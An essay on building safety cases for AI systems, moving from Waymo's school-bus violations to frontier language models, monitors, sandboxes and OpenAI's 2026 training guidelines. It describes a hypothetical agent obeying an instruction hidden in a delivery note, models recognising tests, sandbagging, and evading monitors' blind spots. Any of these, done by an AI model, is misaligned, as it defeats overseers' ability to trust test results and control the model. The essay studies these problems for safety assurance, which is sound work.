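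Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its driverless taxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Waymo's position has some merit. By its own account, its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely every week. People drive past school buses too, and on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. If driverless taxis are safer than the cars that would replace them, taking them off the road at school times could put children at more risk.

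But that reply changes the claim. The software was supposed to stop for school buses, and the district had recorded that it sometimes didn't. A comparison with human drivers might justify the remaining risk once Waymo understood the cause and had shown that the fix worked. In December, Waymo had done neither for the violations that were still to come. Keeping its cars off the road for a few hours each school day would have protected children from failures whose causes nobody had found yet.

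Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. A citation requires a camera on the bus and someone to send the recording to the police, so NHTSA will need to know how many school buses the cars met in that time and how many of those had cameras.

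## Cases for general-purpose AI, which has no fixed envelope

Waymo's engineers could write down what a car should do at a stopped school bus, but nobody can write down what a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, should do in every situation. It responds to almost any request that can be put into words, so the same model may plan a wedding, translate a contract and write software. Developers also use these models to build agents that can send messages, run programs and spend money.

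Suppose the tug company wants an agent to run its dispatch office. The agent would read messages from staff, choose which trailer to move next, and send each tug a route. It would use a language model that the company rents from a supplier. Every step of an assurance case is harder for that model than for the tugs' camera network:

| Step | The tugs' camera network | The rented language model |
|---|---|---|
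| Stating the claim | One task on one site | Almost any task, for anyone with an account |
| Setting the envelope | Limits on speed, load and rain | No comparable limits on a request |
| Finding hazards | A tug can hurt people in a few known ways | Each new ability may bring new hazards |
| Counting failures | Logs show how often someone enters a tug's path | Nobody knows before release what users will ask |
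| Extending results | Engineers can measure how detection changes as the light fades | A reworded request may get the opposite answer |
| Keeping the case valid | The company decides when to retrain | The supplier may change the model without notice |

### Why the earlier steps weaken

A developer can't draw its tests at random from real requests before anyone has made any. It can use the logs of its previous model, but people ask a more capable model for different things. Even a fair sample can be too small for the number of requests. If an assistant passed 30,000 safety tests and then answered ten million requests a day, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or up to 1,000 failures a day.

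Hazard analysis normally starts from what a system is for. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train general-purpose models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what they can do. The list of functions therefore comes from testing instead of design, and it may be incomplete. A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, documents and tools it is given, so the supplier's results for the model alone may not hold in the dispatch office.

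Sensitivity to wording especially undermines closeness arguments. For the tug, the company assumed a proven limit on how much the detection score could change when the light halved. Nobody has such a limit for a change of wording, and users can exploit this by rewording a request and trying again. If each attempt at a forbidden request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who sends 1,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might respond well at first but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

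Small errors also accumulate with agents, because each output becomes the input to the next step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

### The parts of a frontier safety case

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case for such a model into four parts and sketch them for an invented one:

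| Part | What it contains | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its safeguards and the conditions under which the case holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Claims that together imply the objectives | The model isn't capable of causing serious harm, even if it attempts to |
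| Evidence | Results, and how the developer obtained them | Capability tests, expert consultation, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of later improvements |

No operating record could support that objective. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need 30 million years without such an event. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the model lacks the necessary abilities.

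The sketch also contains a rough substitute for a safe operating envelope. It can't exclude particular requests, so it limits how much more capable the model may become. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training that uses over 10% of the original computing power. If the model exceeds that margin, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one. The tug's speed limit has a similar margin, but the company calculated it from measured braking, whereas the developer has only a forecast. Buhl and colleagues don't claim their sketch would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

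Several developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. A safety case covers one system, and it has to justify the framework as well as show that the system complies with it. If a developer shows that its model is below the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, a reviewer can still ask why models below that threshold are safe.

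### Limiting the claim to one use

The tug company needs to claim only that the dispatch agent won't push the strike rate above the target. It doesn't need to show that the rented model is safe in general, so its case can leave out how the model answers questions about chemistry. Two restrictions support the claim. A conventional program passes on only routes on an approved list, and the agent has no access to the speed limits, the scanner or the departure buttons.

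The approved list of routes isn't enough by itself. If the agent sent tugs past the canteen at every shift change and people entered their path twice as often, the expected strike rate would double, even though every route was on the list. The program must also limit traffic on busy roads at busy times. If that keeps the encounter rate near one every ten hours whatever the agent chooses, even random choices from the list would be safe enough, and the supplier could update the model without invalidating the case.

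Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents in military command. They find no support for broad claims about a whole system, but think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. These claims could cover a bounded mission, constraints that software enforces while the agent runs, or the measured spread of results across repeated runs. Where testing can't supply the evidence, they propose naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and stating when the approval expires.

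A developer that sells its model to the public can't limit the claim to one use. It can limit each claim to one kind of harm, such as help with cyberattacks, but the claims together cover only the harms that somebody thought to include.

### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

An inability argument is a worst-case argument. If skilled testers with plenty of time can't get the model to do something dangerous, the developer concludes that users won't manage it either. This requires the testers' effort and tools to at least match those of the most determined user during the whole period that the case covers.

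An inability argument also needs tests that the model fails. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January 2025 that such tests were running out. On one test of fixing errors in laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that inability arguments would fail over the next year. A high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, since real laboratory work involves much more, but it leaves the developer without a low score to cite as evidence that the model can't.

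### Arguing from safeguards

A developer whose model could do serious harm has to argue that something prevents that harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes (closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach) and monitors that check its reasoning and actions. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitors during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). As more people get access to the model, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important.

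The argument for the tug's scanner has the same form. It depends on *c*, the share of the AI's dangerous failures that the safeguard cannot detect. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will catch a plan to cheat if the model writes the plan down, but may miss it otherwise. OpenAI therefore measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from what a model writes and does.

This *c* is harder to estimate than the tug's. Rain hits the scanner's blind spots only by chance, but hostile users will search for a monitor's, and a capable agent may find one while pursuing its task. A value measured on accidental failures could therefore be much too low. To find blind spots before users or agents do, OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. The results are good evidence about models of similar ability but weaker evidence about their successors.

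### Comparing with an existing system

Many tasks have no agreed set of right answers to test a model against, so developers base their argument on marginal risk, the risk the new system adds to what people already face. The tug company could give its agent the messages from 1,000 past shifts and compare the agent's routes with the human dispatcher's.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a developer compares a new model with two earlier versions that have been used safely for over a year. The new model does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is also safe. This inference is weakest for capabilities that only the new model has, because the old benchmarks may not test them. Lee and colleagues also note that baseline systems were often never formally certified.

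Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. If the tests can't detect an increase in harm of less than 10%, each release could be up to 10% more harmful than the last. After ten releases, the newest could be about 2.6 times as harmful as the first, even though every release passed its comparison. Comparing every release with the first would expose this, provided the first was acceptable.

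### The discovery-driven pattern

Lee and colleagues drew on 112 studies to produce a set of templates for AI safety cases. One of them, the discovery-driven pattern, is for systems whose hazards come to light only under testing that resembles real use. It doesn't require a complete hazard list before operation. In the dispatch office, it might work like this:

1. The company limits the claim to a context and a set of controls: the agent is safe for dispatching the four tugs as long as the program checks every route.
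2. It shows that the controls work. No route reaches a tug except through the program.
3. It tests the agent and explains each hazard it discovers. Testers find that the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a delivery note. They conclude that the model doesn't reliably separate the company's instructions from other text it reads.
4. It removes the cause. A conventional program now extracts the trailer number and destination from each note, and the agent receives nothing else.
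5. It tests again and states the remaining uncertainty. In 300 new notes with hidden instructions, the agent obeys none, which limits the failure rate to about 1%.

The explanation in step 3 is the easiest part to get wrong, because several causes can produce the same failure. Lee and colleagues warn that such reasoning is prone to confirmation bias. A good way to test an explanation is to predict a new failure from it. If the model can't separate instructions from other text, it should also follow instructions hidden in staff emails, which the new program doesn't filter. If it does follow them, the explanation gains support and the company needs a wider fix.

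The 300 clean notes concern a hazard that the testers had already found. For undiscovered hazards, the pattern calls for evidence of steady improvement over successive rounds of testing. But a falling number of discoveries can mislead here, as in the tug's hazard workshops. Lee and colleagues illustrate their framework with a government system for evaluating tenders, which shows how a team would use the templates but can't show whether they prevent harm.

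### Judging the finished model or its whole development

Safety engineers object that many assurance cases for frontier AI start too late. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare these cases with established practice in safety engineering. They find that most of the cases are about the decision to deploy a finished model, which is claimed to be safe because testers found nothing wrong. They respond that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

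They want the case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. The developer might record in it, for example, that it altered the training to limit the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, or that it considered in advance whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object to treating a company's safety culture as relevant only to less capable systems, because a careful organisation matters most for the most capable ones.

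This criticism is strong. The tug company would never rely on brake tests alone if its engineers had kept no record of how they designed the brakes. But a brake engineer can predict the effect of a thicker disc, while a model developer often has to test the model to learn what a change in training did. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an aircraft, and the assurance case has to rely more on the final tests.

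### Models that recognise a test

All of these arguments assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the tests. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software written to detect official emissions tests and turn on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model can also learn to tell a test from real use, even if no one intends it to, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

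In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

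A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model sometimes behaved worse.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

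To see what this does to an extension argument, suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *q* of the tests. Only the other tests provide evidence about real use, so after *n* clean runs the limit on the rate of misbehaviour becomes:

95% upper limit ≈ 3/[*n*(1 − *q*)]

| Share of 3,000 clean runs in which the model recognises the test | Runs that count | Upper limit in real use |
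|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 13% | 2,610 | 1 in 870 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The correction is negligible at 13%, but that figure may be too low. Researchers count only the transcripts in which a model mentions the test, and the model may recognise other tests without saying so. It may also recognise tests of dangerous behaviour more often than the rest, since one that offers an easy chance to steal a password can look staged. The average for the whole set would then understate how often the model recognises the dangerous tests.

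Anthropic's later findings make the measured rates look more like minimums. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The report also discussed "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging directly threatens inability arguments, because a model with a low score might lack the ability or might be hiding it.

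Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work. This should lower *q*, but the company doesn't consider more realistic tests sufficient and plans to keep parallel lines of argument. For the dispatch agent, the route-checking program supports one such line, because it blocks a forbidden route whether or not the model classified the situation as a test.

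Incidents in 2026 also showed that developers had wrongly assumed their test environments were isolated from real systems, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes.

### What developers published in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces the attempts that score well. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

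On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

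The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists many of the guidelines. Each one can support an assumption that a safety case for training would need:

| Guideline | Assumption it could support |
|---|---|
| Don't reward attempts that exploit the scoring | Training doesn't teach the model to cheat |
| Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | Monitors can still learn something from that reasoning |
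| Attack the sandbox with versions of the model from the same run | The sandbox can hold the current model |
| Alert a person and pause the run automatically | Someone can intervene before harm occurs |
| Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | Investigators can reconstruct an incident |
| Track test recognition and set levels that block progress | Test results still apply outside the tests |

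A case for a training run has an unusual extension problem because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from smaller runs and earlier versions to whatever the run will produce. Testing versions saved during the run shortens each step of that argument, much as the tug company moves into a new yard in stages.

The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted they would be enough but thought following them in full would be far better than existing practice.

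By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It named its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewing bodies. Neither is an independent third party, which is how Buhl and colleagues describe the typical reviewer.

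At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable a model may become before developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

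Such a limit would define the envelope by the model's abilities instead of its surroundings. Perplexity is easy to measure, but two models with the same perplexity can differ in what they do with tools or after further training. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and a safety case would have to explain why people can still monitor a model within the limits.

### Whether these cases deserve their authority

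Sceptics worry that the term "safety case" gives frontier AI a reputation that other industries earned. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers cite the record of safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to justify using them. If developers adopt the name without the methods, that record gives no reason to trust their safety cases. The danger is "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

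Feakins and colleagues report a sharper criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" (it makes people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that this can happen, but reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

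Defenders also argue that a written case exposes its assumptions to challenge. Feakins and colleagues' own criticism illustrates this. In a published template on cyberattacks, they found that the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They could identify the missing step because the template included both the claim and its intended support. They would have had much less to examine in a press release statement that the model had passed extensive testing.

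That defence is convincing only when critics can see the case and someone can act on what they find. A developer that reviews its own case has a commercial reason to accept a weak argument. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards, so that a company could be cautious without falling behind its rivals.
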